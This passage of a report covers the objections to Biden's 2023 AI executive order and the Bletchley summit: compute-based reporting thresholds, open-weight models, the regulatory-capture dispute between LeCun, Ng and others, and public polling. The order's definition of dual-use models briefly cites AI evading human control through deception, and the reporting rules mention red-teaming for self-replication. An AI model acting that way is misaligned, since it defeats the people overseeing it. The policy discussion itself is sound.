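# The backlash to Biden's AI executive order and the Bletchley summit, October to November 2023

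## What the order and the summit did, and who objected

On October 30, 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to manage the risks of artificial intelligence and required reports from the companies that build the most powerful systems. Two days later, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Both events drew objections from an online movement called effective accelerationism, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and many people who publish or build on freely downloadable AI models. They argued that computing power is a poor basis for regulating a model, that talk of catastrophe helps large AI companies shut out small ones, and that open publication makes AI safer. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

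### The order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can use powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones, and a later president can revoke it. Biden had little alternative to issuing one. The law professor Anu Bradford, cited in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), thought Congress was too polarized to pass meaningful AI legislation soon.

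Much of the 63-page order directed agencies to carry out studies or write guidance, as Time's Henshall explained in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). The Office of Management and Budget, for instance, had 150 days to tell other agencies how to adopt AI while managing its risks. The Commerce Department had to produce guidance on watermarking AI-generated content. Other provisions covered visas for skilled immigrants and discrimination by algorithms in housing, benefits and criminal justice.

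The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the rest cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The competition principle commits the government to address the risk that dominant firms use their chips, computing power, cloud storage or data to disadvantage competitors, which is relevant to the later charge that the order favored big companies.

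The order placed few duties on companies, and these concerned what it calls dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still falls under the definition.

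Developers of these models had to tell the government about their development plans, their physical and digital security measures, and the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, these duties applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a threshold no existing model had reached.

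Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct domestic industry for national security. Both Trump and Biden had used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using it to compel disclosure was "very aggressive" and could be challenged in court. But he doubted that anyone would sue, since nearly all the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily.

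The order did not specify what would happen after a company reported a dangerous model. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, called this "totally unclear." Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release or even order its deletion; Blanchard thought that would stretch the law. Read narrowly, the order required a handful of companies to send in reports, but its opponents often objected to what they expected the government to do with those reports later.

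### The Bletchley summit

The summit brought together about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its best-known product was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement published by the UK government and endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together and to build policies suited to each country. The declaration imposes no rules on companies and endorses a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

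A smaller group went further on the second day. Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Meta and the French startup Mistral AI, which both publish models for anyone to download. This commitment was not binding either, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that nobody had settled which models to test, or when.

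Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The United States announced its own the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the American institute's tasks as developing testing standards, creating standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and giving researchers places to evaluate models. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risk, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

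None of this restricted open publication. But the chair's summary lists stronger measures that participants discussed: turning voluntary promises into law, testing models during training, and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The summary also records a debate about open-source models, which some thought risky and others thought good for innovation and transparency. These discussions gave some grounds for the fear that Bletchley was a first step toward licensing.

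### The objectors and what they wanted

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and opposes most limits on it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a May 2022 Twitter post by Beff Jezos, a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written as beff, he argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. He held that life does this well, intelligent life better, and a capitalist civilization better still. The movement wants to advance this process.

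Another argument against regulation is that regulators work with simple models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, so their interventions misfire. The interventions also suppress the variety on which adaptation depends. In support, the notes cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as the claim that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. On this argument, markets should be free to try everything.

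The argument has two weak points. First, Fisher's theorem describes inherited differences under natural selection, and applying it to AI policy assumes that a failed experiment mainly hurts whoever ran it, which people worried about catastrophic accidents deny. Second, the fact that nature tends toward something is no reason to help it along. One reader illustrated this under the post with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem.

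In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen (2023) reached a similar position through economics. He argued that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in developed societies and resources are limited, he considered technology the only lasting source. He also argued that markets direct technology better than planners can, because buyers and sellers have the relevant knowledge. He endorsed accelerationism by name, defining it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development." AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, he argued, so slowing it down would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder." This argument omits any deaths AI might cause, so it will mainly persuade readers who already believe there would be few.

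Andreessen, who wrote the manifesto, also had money at stake. His firm, a16z, invests in AI startups, and rules that cost a large company little can be a serious burden for a company with ten employees. But his financial interests were mixed, since CJR noted that he had also invested in OpenAI.

Meta had an interest in open models. It had released Llama 2 for download in July 2023, and LeCun was the company's most prominent defender of that policy. He accused people who warned of extinction of promoting regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they regulate rather than the public. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organized a joint statement on openness and safety signed by researchers, companies and civil-society groups, and a16z organized a letter to Biden. Many of the people who signed had no connection to e/acc and were not hostile to regulation in general.

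They were defending open AI models. A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. (Participants in the debate often said "open source," which strictly speaking requires more than the weights.) Anyone who has the file can study the model, run it privately, build a product on it or train it further. OpenAI instead kept the weights for GPT-4 on servers it controlled, and users sent the model questions over the internet. A company that does this can watch for misuse, fix faults, block customers or withdraw the model.

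Further training can also remove safeguards. The developer cannot recall the file, because deleting the original does not affect copies on other people's machines. A flaw discovered a year later remains in every copy whose owner does not replace it. Both sides accepted these facts but disagreed about whether the benefits of wide access outweigh the loss of control, and for which models.

### The sequence of events

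- **October 16:** Andreessen published his manifesto.
- **October 25 to 27:** The British government released a discussion paper on the risks of advanced AI, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the case for the summit in a speech, and seven leading developers published their safety policies.
- **October 30:** Biden signed the order.
- **November 1:** The summit opened and the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
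- **November 2:** Governments and companies agreed the testing plan. By then LeCun had made his accusation of regulatory capture; the Mozilla and a16z texts belong to the same days.
- **November 7 and 8:** The polling firm Ipsos asked Americans about policies of the kind the order contained.

The manifesto appeared two weeks before the order, and e/acc was by then more than a year old, so neither began as a response to the order's text. But their existing arguments gave people a way to interpret the order. The a16z letter did address the order directly.

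### Critics with a different complaint

Other critics thought the summit's organizers had focused on the wrong dangers and invited the wrong people. Representatives of dozens of civil-society groups wrote in an open letter that the summit excluded the workers and communities whom AI would affect most. Trade unions made a similar complaint. Even invited groups urged governments, in a statement quoted by Axios, to "prioritize regulation that addresses well established harms." Stefan van Grieken, who runs the AI company Cradle, compared the event to a firefighters' conference that discusses only a meteor strike.

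The complaint fits the summit better than the order, which dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and work. Even so, according to the chair's summary, summit participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy as future ones. The guest list is harder to defend. Executives of medium-sized technology companies told Axios that they had no way to take part because invitations went to the companies with the largest models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil-society representatives at the summit table, welcomed testing before release but warned that a handful of private actors might further entrench their dominance. She wanted more public oversight to prevent this. LeCun's supporters shared her worry about concentration but mostly wanted less oversight.

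### How widely people shared the objections

Early reactions to the order were mostly favorable. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, found largely positive responses among experts and people in the industry, and OpenAI thanked the administration. Quartz's *Does anyone not like Biden's new guidelines on AI* collected praise from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the data company Scale AI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Praise from OpenAI and Anthropic proves little to someone who suspects regulatory capture, because that person would expect both companies to support the order.

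Hostile reactions came largely from libertarians and technology investors. In Reason (2023), Ronald Bailey argued that US rules would slow American developers while foreign competitors caught up. James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that requiring companies to disclose safety tests might lead them to run fewer. His point has some force, because on Henshall's reading the order explicitly required companies only to report red-teaming results. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a roundup written by someone who found the alarm puzzling, described the reactions of people worried about AI as cautiously optimistic and those of the unworried as "often not measured."

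Opinion polls show that the public's views were far from the accelerationists', although none of the polls tests the objections closely. The most direct poll is the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's executive order*, which surveyed 1,132 registered voters through web panels, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It found 69% in favor of the order and 15% against, with 64% support among Republicans. On testing and monitoring large training runs, 71% wanted stronger requirements and 10% thought them an undue restriction. These figures should be discounted somewhat because the sponsor campaigns for limits on AI development and its announcement paraphrases the questions instead of printing them.

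Ipsos (2023) had no such stake and published its wording. It asked 1,120 adults online how far they supported or opposed "several proposed policy initiatives around AI," without mentioning Biden or the order. Standards and tests to make AI systems safe had 76% support and 12% opposition. Working with other nations on safe AI had 71% support and 15% opposition, while more federal money for AI research had 48% support and 36% opposition. The title, *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, slightly overstates these results. Respondents judged appealing one-line goals with no costs attached, and no question covered compute thresholds or open models.

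The closest evidence on open models is a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from early September, commissioned by the same advocacy group. In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it, and about 30% took neither side. The pollsters simplified the question because they expected few people to know what model weights are. On a question related to regulatory capture, 68% believed that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% attributed those calls to self-interest.

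But the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), based on a September survey of 1,006 adults, reported deep concern about the dominance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in AI, and overwhelming support in both parties for regulating the industry. Its respondents shared the open-source camp's fear of concentrated power and wanted the government to do more about it.

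## The objection to reporting by computing power

Most of the protest against Executive Order 14110 concerned Section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on very large AI models and the machines that train them. The section used computing power to decide which models and machines had to be reported. Critics expected that this test would soon cover small companies and that the reporting duties would grow. Many also thought the government should instead regulate what people do with AI.

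### What companies had to report

The order required reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The company had to report its training plans, security measures and red-team results, who owned and held the model's weights, and what it had done to meet its safety goals.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, described the tests themselves as mandatory, which goes further than the order's wording.

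The order separately required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large enough computing cluster, including individuals, to report its location and computing power.

Three interim thresholds determined what was large enough. An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
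| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The Commerce Department had to replace these numbers with its own technical conditions and update them regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. It could raise or lower the thresholds. It also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

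The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because of fears about engineered pathogens. Katie Link, who worked on biology at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that it would burden open research without improving security much. She argued that the hard part of making a bioweapon is the slow, unpredictable laboratory work.

### How high the thresholds were

The model threshold is a total number of operations, while the cluster threshold is a number of operations per second. A cluster at its threshold, running at full capacity, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run more slowly because they spend much of their time moving data. At 40% of the theoretical maximum, the same run would take 29 days.

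A standard estimate of a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Meta's Llama 2 70B, among the best open models of the time, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that even GPT-4 used only about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

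Training a model that crosses the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is expensive. Epoch AI calculates the cost of a training run by dividing its operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. On Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, at roughly five times the threshold, cost $490 million to train, which implies about $100 million for a run at the threshold. An employee of the image-generation company Midjourney said that one report is nothing to a company spending even $50 million on a training run.

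Some people thought the threshold was much too high. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that many more developers should file reports, because reports were so little trouble to file and gave the government so much information. The commenter also claimed that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations. That was badly wrong, since a single H100 can do that many in three days, and a threshold that low would have applied to students. But the argument doesn't depend on that figure, because if a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could be dangerous, section 4.2 would not require its developer to tell the government about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely and fears human extinction from AI, replied that a substantially lower threshold would have been a strategic error, because it would have immediately affected companies beyond the major labs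 and provoked a worse reaction.

### The protest on X

David Johnston, a user of X, announced that the government had limited "the amount of Math you are allowed to do," and accelerationists took up the slogan "legalize math." Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, pledged at least $100,000 to any lawsuit against an agency that tried to carry out the executive order, and asked others to match him. Kevin Fisher, another opponent, saw the order as a threat to free thought because he expected that people would soon think with the help of language models, and that whoever controlled the models could police their thinking.

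The order put no limit on anyone's calculations. A company could train a model of any size if it reported what it was doing. Several other complaints rested on misreadings:

- One post gave the model threshold as "0.1 exaflops," or 10^17 operations, which is too low by a factor of a billion.
- The same critic feared that a man in Florida who lent his home computer to the search for extraterrestrial life would have to report its location. The cluster rule covered only machines housed together in one data center.
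- The critic also read the questions about protecting weights as a ban on open models above 10 billion parameters. Mowshowitz answered that a developer could simply report that it had put the weights on the internet.

Brian Chau, a writer sympathetic to the accelerationists, nevertheless called compute caps "basically fine." He objected to what the Biden administration might later do with a register of models and data centers, which is a better objection than the slogans. One of Mowshowitz's readers strengthened it by pointing out that the order had introduced terms such as "model weights" and training thresholds into American government. The reader noted that officials can write a new rule for restaurants much more easily when the law already defines a restaurant. On that view, people who expected harmful regulation were right to protest at the first step, even though it looked harmless.

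### Whether the threshold would catch small companies

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, made the best-known argument against a fixed computing threshold. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," Ng (2023) wrote the day after Biden signed the order. As computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold, eventually including small companies that lack the compliance staff of large ones. In a post quoted in *Safety First*, a newsletter from the libertarian magazine Reason (Wolfe, 2023), the investor Paul Graham worried that the government would also come to regulate private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate."

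How soon this would happen depends on prices. Suppose a run at the threshold costs $100 million and the price of computation halves every two years. The run would cost $1 million after about 13 years and $10,000 after about 27. So Ng's concern about small companies was reasonable over a decade or two, and Graham's about individuals was more remote. Both concerns depend on the threshold staying the same, although the order required the Commerce Department to keep it up to date. Mowshowitz pointed out that the department might need to lower it, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same 10^26 operations.

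The first model known to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. This supports the first half of Ng's argument.

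The second half, about small companies, has not come true at 10^26. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed only one other model above the threshold with a numerical estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labeled that estimate speculative. There is no reliable count for 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes gaps in its data on many of the newest models to limited disclosure by developers. Commentators who extrapolate from the size of data centers put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's largest recent model at around 10^27. These are rough guesses, but both models come from the same few rich companies.

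A lower threshold would have proved Ng right sooner. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and their developers included the startups Mistral and Inflection as well as Google and OpenAI.

### Whether reporting duties grow

Ng also warned that governments' reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted "death by a thousand cuts," in which agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime" and Congress would do nothing to stop them. Others cited the boards that review medical and social research on human subjects, which began with a reasonable purpose and now delay harmless studies.

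Mowshowitz agreed that this often happens and said he would side with these critics on almost any other subject. But he thought the developer of an obviously safe model could comply by naming the data center, the amount of computation and the standard tests it had run. The main disagreement was about what the reports should lead to. Mowshowitz hoped for binding safety requirements for the most powerful models, which Ng and Thierer feared. Whether someone welcomes the reports as a step toward such requirements depends on whether they think these models could kill everyone or are ordinary software.

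The order's use of the Defense Production Act made the critics more suspicious. Ng, who associated the act with war and national emergencies, thought that using it "distorts AI through the lens of security." A contributor to Discourse Magazine replied that using the act was neither absurd nor unprecedented, but shared the worry about privacy and a chilling effect on industry.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, kept the 10^26 threshold for models, and raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, whose title described the orders it rescinded as "harmful." Grok-3, the first publicly released model known to exceed the threshold, came out the following month,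 although xAI was presumably training it before the revocation.

The federal duties lasted less than 15 months. Those who predicted unstoppable growth underestimated how easily a new president can revoke an order. But the compute threshold survived. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Mowshowitz's reader had predicted this kind of reuse. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas Biden's order required only reports to the government. It also meets part of Ng's objection, because its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

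The European Union set a lower threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk, which brings additional obligations, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains. Supporters of thresholds expect them to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard that should increase over time, so that it affects only the few companies capable of the largest training runs.

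### Whether computing power measures risk

A computing-power threshold could be easy to comply with and still pick out the wrong models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared it to counting lines of code, according to Tech Newsday's *President Biden takes action on AI regulation* (2023). A program's length doesn't show whether it is harmful, since even a short one may be a virus.

In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that any criterion set in advance, including compute, could predict how risky an individual model would be. Further training can change a published model's behavior while using far less computing power than the reporting threshold. Companies might also keep their models just under the threshold to avoid reporting. Even so, they thought reports on many models could give the government a better picture of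 the overall risks, and they judged the order good news on balance for people who favor openness.

The case for reporting by computing power is that it can identify the models that deserve a closer look before anyone can test them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* starts from the finding that models trained with more data, parameters and computation generally become more capable. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins. Samuel Hammond, the economist who had expected the government to go on to block releases, supported the threshold for this reason and called it "the light-touch approach."

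Later research has mostly moved toward a limited role for training compute. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended thresholds as a first filter that should trigger further scrutiny but not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly advises against using training compute alone, though it recognizes that compute can be measured, predicted before training and verified by outsiders.

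The proxy has become weaker since 2023 because companies now put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which improves a model after its initial training on text, and into letting a finished model work longer on each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses initial training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less initial training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could get similar gains more cheaply from later training. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below Biden's threshold, so GPT-5's initial training fell below it too. The researchers Transformer interviewed expected initial training runs to grow again once companies had built more data centers.

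Small models have also improved. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, as comparable to it on several benchmarks. On the mathematics test charted in the report, Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored above 90%. That gap is larger than "comparable" suggests, but small for such a large difference in size.

Training thresholds do not cover the computation a model uses after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing regimes, finds that none attaches any duty to it. The paper also reports four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging a model already trained, and using more computation when the model answers. It still recommends thresholds for an initial screening. Compute does predict capability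 to some extent, so Delangue's comparison with lines of code goes too far, but a regulator who relied on compute alone would miss more today than in 2023.

### Regulating applications instead

Ng wanted the government to regulate AI "at the application layer," meaning the products people build with a model. A medical chatbot would have to meet medical standards, but the general model it was built on would face no rules of its own. Richard Socher, who ran the search company You.com, took a similar view.

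Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, said that someone could download a small program that recognizes objects, train it to classify people by ethnicity, and mount it with a gun on a robot dog. The result would be a deadly weapon, but its program would have fewer than 100 million parameters, far too few to reach any threshold in the order. Fan was right that the reporting rule would not cover this weapon. But his example is an argument for additional rules about weapons, and much of Biden's order already dealt with particular uses of AI.

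Hammond replied that nobody can list the uses of a highly general model in advance, because its abilities may surprise even its developer. Mowshowitz added that application rules could require more surveillance than compute rules. To stop people from misusing a general model, the government might have to monitor what they ask it to do, whereas a compute threshold applies only to a few large training runs. He also argued that if the weights are public, someone will eventually try every harmful application. Ng's approach works well when a harm belongs to a recognizable product with an accountable seller, but badly for a cyberattack carried out with a general-purpose model, since the attacker will not apply for approval.

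The Trump administration eventually adopted a test of capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and to use the results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." It also asks developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

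A capability benchmark answers the complaint that compute is a poor proxy, because officials would measure a dangerous ability directly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. But officials can only test a model that already exists, so testing cannot give the early warning that reports on planned training could. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much stronger intervention than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order.

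## The charge of regulatory capture

Andrew Ng argued that the compute threshold was badly designed, and he also questioned the motives of people who wanted any rules. At the end of October 2023, he and Yann LeCun accused large AI companies of using fear of extinction to obtain regulation that would protect them from competitors.

Marc Andreessen had already made this accusation in June, when he warned of chief executives who stood to profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors," as Fortune (2023) recounted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told lawmakers in May that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things."

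### The exchange

LeCun was conciliatory at first. On September 19, LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that companies should develop AI openly, but conceded that not every model should be open. He made no accusations, praised the White House's voluntary safety commitments, which Meta had joined, and welcomed work with regulators on red-teaming standards.

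A month later he told the Financial Times, "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety." PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to October 19. He blamed a "superiority complex" at leading companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. He also thought regulation was premature because nobody yet had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, and he compared it to regulating jet airlines in 1925.

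The public quarrel began on Sunday, October 29. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had written on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. LeCun replied that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture of the industry. He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI."

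Some outlets misreported this post. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* said it was addressed to Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, among the accused instead of Amodei. DailyAI embeds both Tegmark's post and the opening of LeCun's reply, which names Amodei. LeCun wrote that the scientists were helping people who wanted to ban *open* research, but CNBC reported him as saying that the executives were helping people who wanted to ban highly advanced AI. He accused the executives of acting in their own interest and the scientists of letting themselves be used.

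Ng's interview with the Australian Financial Review followed on October 30, according to Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). He went further than LeCun, saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction," and that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quotes him calling proposals to license AI "massively, colossally dumb." He favored "thoughtful regulation," but thought no regulation would be better than what governments were proposing. Asked about Altman, his former student, Ng said he could not read Altman's mind.

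Most of the replies came on October 31. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis told CNBC he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, loss of control over future systems, and immediate harms such as misinformation. He wanted to start on regulation before the dangers were imminent. His denial of the motive did little to reassure open developers, because he described misuse as partly a question of who has access to the systems.

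Hinton replied to Ng, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." He also mocked the case for openness by suggesting that people open-source nuclear weapons too. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Bengio shared part of the worry about corporate influence, and told Business Insider that governments writing regulation should listen to independent voices, not only to technology companies.

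At an event in London just before the summit, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, compared warnings about AI to past "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. He also described a "Dutch auction" in which people tried to outdo each other's outlandish theories (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). Clegg was arguing that the warnings were silly, which is a separate matter from whether anyone profits from them.

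### How the argument works

The charge has four steps:

1. The leaders of large AI labs warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Governments respond with rules, such as a requirement to get a license before training or releasing a model.
3. The rules burden small companies and open developers more than they burden the large labs.
4. The small and open developers drop out, and a few companies control AI.

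The third step assumes that compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose lawyers, auditors and security staff cost $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and 40% for a startup that sells $5 million. In a later letter, Ng gave the example of commercial hair braiding, for which many US states require hundreds of hours of training despite the tiny health risk.

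If a rule requires developers to monitor how customers use a model, or to withdraw it after an accident, an open developer that has published the model's weights cannot comply, however much it spends.

LeCun thought the consequences would go well beyond the software market and threaten democracy and cultural diversity. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so a few companies in China and on the US West Coast would control everyone's "digital diet."

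All four steps could happen without anyone planning them. Ng claimed that companies spread fear on purpose. LeCun was less consistent about motive. According to VentureBeat, he joked that at least one Big Tech company, his own, was "not lying about AI existential risk," but then added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried." In a post collected on Hugging Face, he called Hassabis sincere. Sincere executives can still recommend rules that entrench their own companies, so LeCun's prediction about the effect could be right even if Ng was wrong about the motive.

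### Whether the warnings were sincere

Hinton's resignation from Google is good evidence that he wasn't warning about AI to protect the company, and Bengio and Tegmark were university professors with no large lab to protect. LeCun treated such people as honest but said their fears were useful to others, which explains why they gave the same warnings as the executives. Ng's account doesn't explain this. But the independence of these three isn't much evidence about Altman's motives.

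Ng also blamed "large tech companies," but most of their leaders were not warning of extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, played down the idea in June 2023. If fear of extinction were so useful against competitors, more of these companies should have encouraged it.

The best evidence for the charge comes from OpenAI. When Sutskever explained why the company had stopped publishing details of its models, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," though he expected it to become a stronger reason as models improved. The remark shows that competition influenced what OpenAI disclosed, but not that the company invented the danger or wanted the government to impose secrecy on others.

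In Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, describes belief in existential risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech uses to promote its products and strengthen its position. Her version of the charge did not depend on anyone lying. She was a longstanding critic of the industry, so the suspicion was not confined to companies with open models to defend.

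The most prominent accusers had commercial interests of their own. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become a common platform, as Google's Android is for phones, and then sell services on top. It added that LeCun could work wherever he liked and probably believed what he said. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had startup investments to protect, and it later backed xAI and Mistral, a publisher of open models. Commercial interest discredits a16z's accusations about as much as it discredits Altman's warnings, so the argument has to be settled on other grounds.

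### Whether the order favored large companies

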